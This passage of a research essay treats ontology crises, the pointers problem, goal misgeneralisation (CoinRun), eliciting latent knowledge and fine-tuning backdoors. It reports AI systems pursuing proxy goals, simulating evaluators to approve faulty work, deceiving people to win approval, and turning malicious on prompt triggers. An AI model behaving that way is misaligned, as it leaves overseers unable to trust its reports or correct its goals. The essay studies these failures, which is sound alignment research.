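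The designers could instead limit the agent to hypotheses they can read. Arbital's example, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms, in which every carbon atom carries the label 6, so counting diamond is easy. But our universe isn't made of classical atoms, so when this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available explanation is that a giant computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what it would do as a result.

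Arbital points out that an agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves just like one that believes in them but values them all equally. In both cases, those universes don't affect which action is best, so the agent's choice depends entirely on the other universes it thinks possible, however unlikely they are.

When a diamond-making agent learns nuclear physics, it should conclude that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the problem of getting an agent to do this *utility rebinding*, and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. According to Arbital, the problem will probably come up long before an AI discovers new physics, because the AI is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds much sooner.

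### One thing underneath

Rebinding is easiest when exactly one thing in the new ontology corresponds to the old one, as when chemists found that water is H2O. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends, as a default, that people who learn that X consists of Y value Y as they valued X. In this case, they would conclude that heat is made of parts and that warm water is as good as it ever was, rather than despair because there is "really" no heat.

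Physics alone doesn't establish this rule. Someone who decided that only fundamental heat was worth having, and so stopped caring about warmth, would be consistent, and so would someone who valued the motion of particles. Neither would have a reason to adopt the other's values. Arbital's argument appeals to undecided people's sense that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing. We can't rely on an AI to share that sense, so its designers would have to include the default in *G*.

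Even a single hidden kind can raise questions that nobody could have asked before. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the designers of an AI that values diamonds would have to decide whether a diamond made of it counts. Arbital compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities and lack others. Even when the facts about neutrons or brains are clear, the designers still have to decide what they value.

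### Jade

Until the 1860s, jade seemed to be one kind of stone. Chemists then found that it was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and English speakers kept calling both "jade". Nothing about the stones shows that this was a mistake, or that it would have been a mistake to use the word only for jadeite, as one community does in Baker's quiz-show example.

Suppose an agent has to buy a hundred kilograms of jade, and the value of the purchase is the fraction of it that is jade. If the agent treats the two minerals as rival hypotheses, each with probability 0.5, every mixture has an expected value of 0.5, and the agent would give up almost 0.5 to find out which mineral is right. If both minerals count, every mixture has a value of 1 and the agent has nothing to find out. It also has nothing to find out if the designers never decided, although it could ask them to decide now. A probability distribution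 over targets is suitable only when there is a fact the agent doesn't know. Arbital similarly recommends that an agent ask its programmers about ambiguities instead of pursuing a weighted mixture of the possible targets.

The designers' answer should depend on what they want the stone for. According to Ian Hacking's *Putnam's theory of natural kinds and their names is not the same as Kripke's*, Putnam thought hidden structure usually determines a natural kind, but always insisted that what counts as a kind depends on people's interests. A sculptor may accept either mineral, while a geologist may need one of them. A rule such as "the same stuff as these samples" doesn't specify which interests matter.

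In a similar example from Arbital, people value the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single kind of warmth. After learning that the two have different causes, they might still value both or change their minds about one. The default rule, to value Y as one valued X, gives both kinds the old value, but according to Arbital there may be good reasons to depart from it here.

### Phlogiston and ghosts

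Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Modern chemistry has no such substance, so a machine with the goal of collecting phlogiston would have no target. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

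If *G* returns a utility function that gives every outcome the same value when there is no phlogiston, the agent will have no preferences only if it is certain that there is none. If it gives a probability of 0.999 to there being no phlogiston and 0.001 to there being some, the first possibility has no effect on its choices, so the second determines them completely. The agent might then use all its resources to look for phlogiston, for the same reason that AIXI-atomic pursues diamonds outside the simulation. It would be safer for *G* to return a signal that there is no target, with a separate instruction to stop and ask when that signal is likely to be correct.

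The designers would also have to say how bad a match must be before *G* gives that signal. Joseph Priestley, who believed in phlogiston, called the gas we know as oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. If someone in his day had told a machine to bring dephlogisticated air to a sickroom, it should have brought oxygen. The theory behind the name was false, but the machine could have matched the samples of the gas that Priestley had produced. So a rule that contains an empty term can still have a target, depending on whether the samples or the theory take priority when they conflict.

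### The islanders and the aeroplane

For some terms, the target seems to depend on the order in which people discover things. Jackman's *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999) adapts an example from the philosopher Mark Wilson. On an isolated island, all the birds fly and nothing else does. The islanders have a word, "ave", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things.

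One of them, Edwin, sees an aeroplane in the sky and calls it an ave. When it lands, he realises that not all aves are alive, and he thinks he meant *flying thing* all along. But if he had first seen the aeroplane on the ground, he would have said it wasn't an ave. On seeing it take off, he would have concluded that other things can fly too, and he would have thought he meant *bird* all along. He doesn't think he has changed the meaning of the word in either case.

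Something like this may have happened with gold. Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Normativity and Use* explains that platinum passed the old tests for gold, such as dissolving in aqua regia, a mixture of strong acids. When eighteenth-century chemists learned to tell the two apart, platinum made up a tiny proportion of what people had called gold, so the chemists decided it had been mistaken for gold. Jackman thinks that if the large South African deposits of platinum had been found earlier, people would have concluded that there were two types of gold.

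Jackman argues that later use helps to settle what a word meant earlier. On his view, if the islanders go on to see the aeroplane in the air, "ave" meant *flying thing* even before anyone had seen an aeroplane. Wilson instead thought the evidence for a word's extension should be limited to behaviour that one could reasonably extrapolate from how people used the word at the time.

Alternatively, on Hartry Field's theory of partial reference, "ave" partly refers to birds and partly to flying things before the aeroplane arrives. A sentence is true only if it is true on both interpretations, and false only if it is false on both. "Some aves are tasty" is then true and "Aves are found only on this island" is false. "All aves lay eggs" is neither, because it is true of birds and false of flying things. Jackman objects that this treats a word whose meaning is still open like a word that rests on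 a confusion, such as a name someone uses for a pair of twins, thinking they are one person.

Suppose the islanders had built a machine to protect aves. On Jackman's view, the context that fixes the machine's target includes events after the islanders wrote the goal, so a machine that can affect those events can choose its own target. For example, if aeroplanes are hard to protect, it can make sure the islanders first see one parked on a beach. The child who chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask raises the same problem. So even if Jackman is right about meaning, Field's approach seems better for writing goals. The machine would protect birds, which count as aves on both interpretations, and ask before doing anything about aeroplanes. It could still influence the answer by how it describes an aeroplane, but it would at least have a reason to ask.

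### A language that survives the change

If the agent's old and new models could describe the world in a common language, *G* could take its inputs in that language. The canonical descriptions in Chalmers's test are meant to be in such a language, since they use no words that a Twin Earth case could affect. Chalmers doesn't require them to be in the vocabulary of physics, and he allows that one scenario may have many canonical descriptions. These descriptions imply one another, so a thought has the same truth value whichever one we use. If an AI's inputs had this property, it wouldn't matter whether the AI described a lake in terms of atoms or fields.

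This works for Chalmers because he assumes ideal reasoners and an ideal language. Even under those assumptions, it doesn't help with "ave", because there may not yet be a fact about what the word covers. Edwin could learn every fact about aeroplanes from a complete description and still reach a different verdict depending on which page he read first.

A real AI would need something less ideal. One candidate is its inputs and outputs, because the signals from a camera stay the same when the AI changes its theory of what causes them. But a goal defined only by those signals would have the same faults as the sensor goal in the tank example. The other candidate is structure, meaning how states lead to one another, whatever the AI calls them. Peter de Blanc's procedure for translating goals uses both.

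### De Blanc's procedure

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has a utility function for its old model of the world and has just adopted a better model. Both models have a finite number of states, which the agent can't observe directly. In each model, the current state and the action determine the probability of each next state, and that next state determines the probability of each sensor reading. The two models have the same actions and possible readings.

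For each action *x*, a matrix *T*<sup>*x*</sup> gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix *A* gives the probability of each reading in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Define a map *φ* that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a map *ψ* that does the reverse.
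2. Choose the two maps so that each model, with the help of translation, predicts as nearly as possible what the other predicts.
3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that *φ* assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

To measure how well the predictions agree, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For probability distributions *p* and *q*, this is

*D*(*p* || *q*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log(*p*<sub>*i*</sub> / *q*<sub>*i*</sub>).

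It is 0 when the two are the same, and it is large when *q* gives a low probability to something that *p* makes likely. For matrices, we add up the divergences of the columns. The maps should make the following total as small as possible:

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> || *ψT*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*φ*) + *D*(*A*<sub>1</sub> || *A*<sub>0</sub>*φ*) + Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> || *φT*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup>*ψ*) + *D*(*A*<sub>0</sub> || *A*<sub>1</sub>*ψ*).

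In the first term, we start from a new state, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The term is small if this gives nearly the same answer as the new model. The second term compares the sensor readings, and the last two terms make the same comparisons in the other direction. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the sensor terms, where the sizes of the matrices don't fit. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

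In de Blanc's example, the agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. The first three columns of this table show the best result from ten runs. The last column shows what the same map would give an agent that wanted to stand in the second place from the left.

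| New place | Old place or places | Utility for "right-hand end" | Utility for "second from the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same, but the other goal changes slightly because the agent now gets some value from standing in the middle. That isn't obviously wrong, but the designers never said the middle was half as good.

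De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of most places, but the new middle place comes back as itself only about 28% of the time, because the old model has nothing corresponding to it. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and that both models use the same time steps.

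### Two identical rooms

De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. This seems sensible, since the labels in the new model may mean nothing to the designers. But the structure doesn't always determine a single map.

Suppose an agent's old model has two rooms, A and B. The agent can stay where it is or cross to the other room, and its sensor gives the same reading in both. It has a utility of 1 for being in A and 0 for being in B. The new model also has two rooms, C and D, which work the same way. One map pairs C with A and D with B, and another pairs C with B and D with A. Both translate every prediction perfectly, so each has a total divergence of 0, and every other map does worse. The agent wants to be in C under the first map and in D under the second. If it averaged the two, each room would have a utility of 0.5 and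 it would no longer care where it was.

The same thing happens in any model with a symmetry. Let *P* be a relabelling of the old states that leaves all the probabilities in the old model unchanged. If *φ* and *ψ* are the best maps, then *Pφ* and *ψP*<sup>−1</sup> are equally good, because the two relabellings cancel out in every prediction. The translated utilities will differ unless the goal has the same symmetry. The corridor doesn't have this problem, because moving left and moving right are different actions, which would distinguish the two ends even if they looked alike.

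An agent could break the tie by using its history. If it believed it was in A just before it changed models, it should match A with whichever room it is in now. De Blanc's procedure doesn't use this history, because it compares the models without considering the agent's location in them. Oscar and his twin also needed more than structure, since their planets have the same structure and only the twins' positions distinguish H2O from XYZ. A translation between ontologies therefore needs something like the centre of a centred world.

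### Learning the words again

A critic commenting on Arbital's page argues that the problem comes from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to do it by hand, within a particular model of the world. A realistic AI would have to learn from experience what words like "programmer" refer to. If its theory of physics changed, it could use the same method again, or its beliefs about what the word refers to might change along with its other beliefs. The critic accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thinks this is a strange way to describe it.

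Some of Arbital's suggestions are quite close to this. An agent might identify diamonds as the things that cause pictures of diamonds, or as whatever fits a description of their structure, and repeat the search whenever its model changed. If the search gave several answers, the agent could ask its programmers, but it would have to find them in its new model too. An agent whose goal described the programmers as made of fundamental carbon atoms would fail to find them if the new model contained no such atoms.

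The critic's reply seems right about the meanings of words. Current language models already handle "carbon" in both chemistry and nuclear physics without a hand-written translation between the two. But a method for learning what a word refers to still requires some choice about jade and carbon-14.

### Values in someone else's model

De Blanc's agent translates between two models of its own. Wentworth considers an AI that has to translate a person's values into its own model. He represents the person as an ideal reasoner whose model of the world consists of variables connected by cause and effect. Most of these are *latent* variables, which the person infers but doesn't observe directly, like the tree behind a pattern of light or the happiness behind a smile. The person's utility depends on them. Let *X* stand for the latent variables and *u* for the utility function. Given some evidence,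 the person chooses the action *a* with the highest

E[*u*(*X*) | *a*, evidence].

The expectation is the person's own estimate, so an AI that tried to raise it could do so by deceiving the person. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. They rank the worlds with pictures of mass graves low, and the AI concludes that they want genocides to stay out of the news. To avoid this, the AI has to aim at *u*(*X*) itself. But *X* is a set of variables in the person's head, and the AI's model may have nothing that corresponds to them.

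Wentworth calls the search for a correspondence the *pointers problem*. An AI that plans with the person's model may make badly wrong predictions, but the person's values may be undefined in the AI's own model. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of whole worlds doesn't solve this, because they may not understand the actions. Genetic engineering, for instance, might not have fitted into the world model of anyone who lived before modern science. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because people may care about the happiness of strangers they can't affect, and none of their choices will reveal how much.

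Putnam's Oscar is a simple case of the pointers problem. His variable "water" corresponds to H2O, which doesn't appear in his model. With a theory of reference, the AI could find H2O from Oscar's variable and his surroundings. Wentworth asks for a precise version of such a theory, which the AI could also use to recognize when a variable refers to nothing.

Perhaps no single method is right for everyone, because people differ in how they want others to handle their mistaken beliefs. Someone who leaves food for ghosts might want the custom to continue after learning that there are none, or might feel foolish and stop. If no single method is right, the AI has to learn both what people value now and how they revise their values when their picture of the world changes.

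### Do different minds find the same trees?

Wentworth thinks many latent variables do correspond to something real. Trees form a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you about others. An alien or an AI with a very different model of the world could notice this pattern too, because it is useful for prediction. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, very different minds that learn about the same world will tend to arrive at many of the same high-level concepts. If the hypothesis is true, an AI's model will usually contain something close to what people mean by "tree" or "diamond", and *G* can refer to it.

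Researchers can test a version of this by comparing neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024), tested whether captions that a language model represented as similar belonged to pictures that a model trained on images also represented as similar. Language models that were better at their own task agreed more with the image models. But even the highest agreement score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is unclear how much of the gap between that score and 1 is noise.

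In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues got a stronger result for text. They translated between different models' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which models represent texts, without any examples of the same text in both models. Their method looks for translations that produce realistic embeddings in the other model, preserve the relations between texts, and return nearly the original when reversed. The translated embeddings were close to those the second model gives the same texts.

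This is very similar to what de Blanc was trying to do, but on a much larger scale than his corridor. It also suggests that symmetry is less of a problem in practice than in the example of the two rooms, because the meanings of millions of texts are related so irregularly that there may be only one good way to line them up.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues show that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. The representations still matched in which things were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

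These results favour a modest version of the hypothesis. Networks come to group things in similar ways, which should help an AI find roughly the right category for "tree" or "jade". But people wrote the texts and captions and took most of the pictures, so the networks may partly be learning human concepts from us instead of finding them independently. That is encouraging for an AI trained on human data, but we can infer little from it about an AI that later develops its own, better physics.

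Agreement about neighbours is also too coarse to settle the hard cases. Jadeite and nephrite are close neighbours in any sensible representation, as are carbon-12 and carbon-14. Two models could have almost all the same neighbours for "jade" and still differ on whether they classify a given stone as jade.

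## Can training instil the intended function?

Designers usually reward a neural network for what it does in a range of training environments, rather than writing out its goal function. The network learns behaviour that earns reward in those environments. But many goal functions fit the same training record, and they can return different targets in environments outside training.

Suppose there are ten possible environments, the right liquid to fetch in each is one of two, and the designers can train a machine in seven of them. If it fetches the right liquid in all seven, 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 functions still fit its record, and only one of them is right everywhere. A machine trained only on Earth would have a perfect record whether it had learned to fetch H2O or to fetch whatever fills the local lakes, and more training on Earth wouldn't distinguish the two.

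Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two reward functions if the same policies are best by both under all the conditions that occur in training. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended function and a very different one, a training method that could produce any agent that does well in training may produce one that later pursues the wrong function. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that the method doesn't favour some of these agents over others. Real training methods do favour some functions, and it takes experiments to find out which.

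### The coin and the wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

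The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin to explain how AI models can acquire the wrong goals.

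When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere. Both changes added levels in which running to the wall isn't a sure way to get the coin. But designers can add such levels only if they realise that the coin's position might matter, and they could miss other differences, as anyone in 1750 would have missed the difference between water and XYZ.

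It is also hard to say whether the original agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall. The agent consists of an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming and so guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimates were highest just before it. The actor and the critic had learned different functions, and neither was the intended one.

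In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the intended function is unclear. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. They count this as a failure only if the designers wanted lines rather than gems. Training on yellow lines can't settle which the designers wanted, just as people's use of "jade" before the 1860s didn't settle whether the word covered both minerals.

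### Choosing among the candidates

An agent could work out where the candidate functions disagree and ask which one its designers meant. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with a method they call concept extrapolation. They first trained an agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the right. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared images from these levels with situations that had or hadn't earned reward before, and produced two reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

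The agent can show a person one typical picture for each function and ask which function is correct, so the answer is a single bit. Without an answer, a "prudent" version of the agent maximises the average of the two functions. Averaging makes sense here, unlike in the case of jade, because the designers meant one of the two. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
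|---|---|
| Always moves or jumps to the right, at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of the two functions | 65.42% |
| Maximises the function a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat random movement to the right, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it, whereas the agent with the chosen function went back for the coin.

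Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the method could scale to a full solution, but one game is weak evidence for that. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check why it found the right two candidates. A person's answer can't select the intended function if it isn't among the candidates. The agent also had to explore levels with moved coins before it could ask a useful question. That won't work where the first visit to a new environment is dangerous.

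Another approach is to change the training objective. Suppose one level in a thousand has its coin away from the wall. An agent that always runs to the wall misses those coins but still gets 99.9% of the possible reward, so maximising average reward does little to correct it. An agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward it gets. A method that tries to minimise the worst regret would concentrate on the rare level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In tests in simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. They also depend on the designers being able to generate the rare level.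 If no available level distinguishes two functions, an agent's regret is the same under both.

Designers who can't rule out the wrong functions might at least predict which one a network will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some were then trained again with a different object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair, and scored how strongly each agent preferred each object. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in 89.73% of pairs not used to calculate them. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects.

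Shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour. This is the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features the second goal didn't have. If the two goals shared a feature, such as red, the agent came to value red more and learned less about the new shape. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

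Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple model, in which a few numbers represent the agent's values and change during training in whatever way would earn more reward. This is encouraging, but there were only 12 kinds of training object, and it was obvious which features to include in the model. For a system that learns from most of the internet, choosing those features would be much of the problem.

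### Two reporters with the same record

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives an example in which the wrong function is to predict human judgement. An AI protects a diamond in a vault. A network called the *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans might involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must in some form have inferred that the replacement or tampering will happen.

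The designers therefore train a second network, the *reporter*, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes that people can judge reliably, such as ones in which a weak AI runs the vault. Let *z* be what the predictor has worked out about a scene, and *v* the footage and the plan. Let *a* be the step from a view of the scene to an answer. Two possible reporters are:

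- the *direct translator*, which answers *a*(*τ*(*z*)), where *τ* translates the predictor's knowledge into the terms people use;
- the *human simulator*, which answers *a*(*β*(*v*)), where *β*(*v*) is what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan.

The predictor might, for example, record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator would find the diamond's coordinates and check which of these places they fall in. Its *τ* is a translation between ontologies, like the one de Blanc wanted. It should be easier to learn if different minds form similar concepts.

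In every training scene, *τ*(*z*) and *β*(*v*) lead to the same answer, so the two reporters score the same. They disagree when the footage would fool a person, which is when the designers need the reporter. If people mislabel a training scene, the simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the translator.

Friedl and colleagues formalise both points as theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible under all conditions will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour any capable agent over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. In one of their examples, a network learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the network may have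 learned to predict the engineer's verdict, and so approve code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second theorem doesn't give a probability, so the translator could still be the usual result. But the risk is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct ones.

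Designers could try to make training favour the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so it should earn less reward. But a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose a situation consistent with the footage, and then describe that situation, so its answers would vary without being honest.

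Another idea is to make the evaluator's quality an input to the function. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of differing reliability and tells it how reliable each one is. Users then ask the model for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This avoids tying the model to one evaluator's mistakes. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate from imperfect ones, and more than one function will fit the training data.

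The impossibility result covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the network. It also assumes that the agent and its developers model the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

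### Goals that change with the prompt

Language models offer a different kind of evidence, because one model can seem to have different goals in different conversations. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The examples fitted both "use old names for birds" and "answer as people did back then", and the model had learned something closer to the second.

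The researchers also used the *Terminator* films. In the first, set in 1984, a machine tries to kill a woman. In the second, a machine of the same type sides with the humans. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the good machine's goals. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the machine in the first film, although the fine-tuning hadn't included any examples of that.

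In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that standard safety tests can miss such goals. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad examples with a larger number of good ones. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a malicious answer to their standard questions. But when they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were malicious.

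The effect was larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now several generations old. With 20% insecure code, both models looked well behaved on the standard questions. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were malicious. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 helpful conversations *after* the insecure code didn't remove the problem. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept some of their old preferences after a second stage of training.

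Training can also go wrong even when every example is good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on data that was aligned in its original context gave unsafe and discriminatory responses, and warns that checking examples one at a time may therefore not be enough. If an answer is right only in certain circumstances, a model that learns to give it regardless has learned the wrong function.

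### One rule or several goals

We could describe any of these models by a function from prompts to goals, but we could also describe a thermostat that aims at 20 degrees by day and 16 by night by a function from times to goals. The thermostat has two goals and a clock that switches between them. If the clock is wrong, the thermostat does nothing to find out the right time. By contrast, the agent that tested the lakes before filling the tank had a single goal, to supply whatever liquid the rule picked out, and the right liquid depended on a fact the agent could be wrong about.

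The difference affects what a system does when it is unsure of its context. Imagine a machine that protects people in most years but attacks them in 1984, and doesn't know what year it is. If it follows a single rule that specifies what to do in each year, it has a reason to look at a calendar. If it currently has the goal of protecting people, and looking at the calendar might replace that goal with another, then not looking serves its current goal better. A system with a single rule should also treat a statement about its context as evidence, and ignore that statement if the system has good reason to think it false.

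By this standard, Dubiński and colleagues' results look more like switching. A request for Python formatting isn't evidence of any fact that would make malicious answers right. The researchers also tested *inoculation prompts*, instructions added to bad training examples to make the behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model won't learn to be malicious in general. After this training, prompts of a similar form could trigger malicious answers even if they meant the opposite. The models apparently responded more to how the prompt was written than to the situation it described.

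The *Terminator* model is closer to having one rule, since it extended its behaviour to a year that wasn't in the fine-tuning examples. The rule might be "pursue what this character pursues in the film set in that year". A useful test would be a prompt that gives the year as 1984 but is full of news from 2025. If the model still adopted the murderous goals, the number itself would probably be the trigger. But following one rule doesn't make a system safe. The rule about the films returns different goals in different years, and the model's designers would presumably have preferred a machine that protects people in all of them.

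Changing the prompt also differs from moving a thinker to Twin Earth, because a new prompt changes the model's internal state as well as its surroundings. It is more like telling Oscar something. A closer parallel to Twin Earth would be training the same network in exactly the same way on two libraries from 1750, one on each planet, that contain exactly the same strings of letters. The two models would be duplicates. This leaves open whether "water" refers to H2O in one model's outputs and XYZ in the other's, or to nothing at all.

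### Do language models refer to anything?

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) implies that the two models' words could refer to different liquids. They imagine ants leaving tracks in the sand that happen to look like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't mean anything. But if Luke, who has read only that sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends it in a text message, he has said something false about Peano. Luke can't tell Peano from Gödel, who proved the result, but his word still refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

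A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's lack of experience of the world needn't stop its words from referring. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words. They think its ordinary use of language is some reason to say it does, but they don't claim to have settled the question. They also distinguish between a model's *words* referring to things and the *model* referring to them. This distinction matters for goals because "water" in a robot's written plan might refer to H2O, thanks to the word's history, while the robot itself pursues any clear liquid.

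In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) also explain an AI system's content by its causal history, but they argue that existing theories are modelled too closely on humans and need adapting. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases to match human assessors' scores. The same initial network could have learned to predict people's political views from different training data, so plausibly its history makes the number a measure of creditworthiness.

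But SmartCredit has the same ambiguity as the two reporters. Its training scores came from the assessors, so its output might represent how creditworthy Lucie is or what an assessor would have thought of her, and its causal history leads back to both. Cappelen and Dever could appeal to the designers' purpose, which would favour creditworthiness. That may settle what the score means to the bank, but it doesn't show which of the two the output would match in cases that assessors usually get wrong.

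Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that history is enough to give a model's outputs meaning. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window," though everyone else can see what it is. Most people judge her statement false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she meant. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, language models don't have such intentions, so there is no fact about which kind of bat a model's sentence is about. They extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could have had countless meanings and a speaker's intention is needed to determine which language's conventions apply. They allow that people can still learn true things from a model's outputs.

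The argument is stronger for "bat" than for "Peano", because the history of "bat" leads to two kinds of thing, the animal and the club. Even with "bat", the model may contain something that plays part of the role of an intention. If it goes on to describe the bat's wings, its internal state was presumably already different from one that would have led it to describe the handle. It is harder to say whether that difference amounts to an intention.

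A sceptic could go further and say that AI systems have dispositions but no content. This wouldn't undermine the experiments with coins and mazes. Langosco and colleagues count an agent as goal-directed if its movements are more probable assuming it is maximising some reward than assuming it isn't. Brown and Young define an agent's preferences by which objects it reaches first. Designers can compare such dispositions with the function they intended, whether or not anything in the system is *about* coins.

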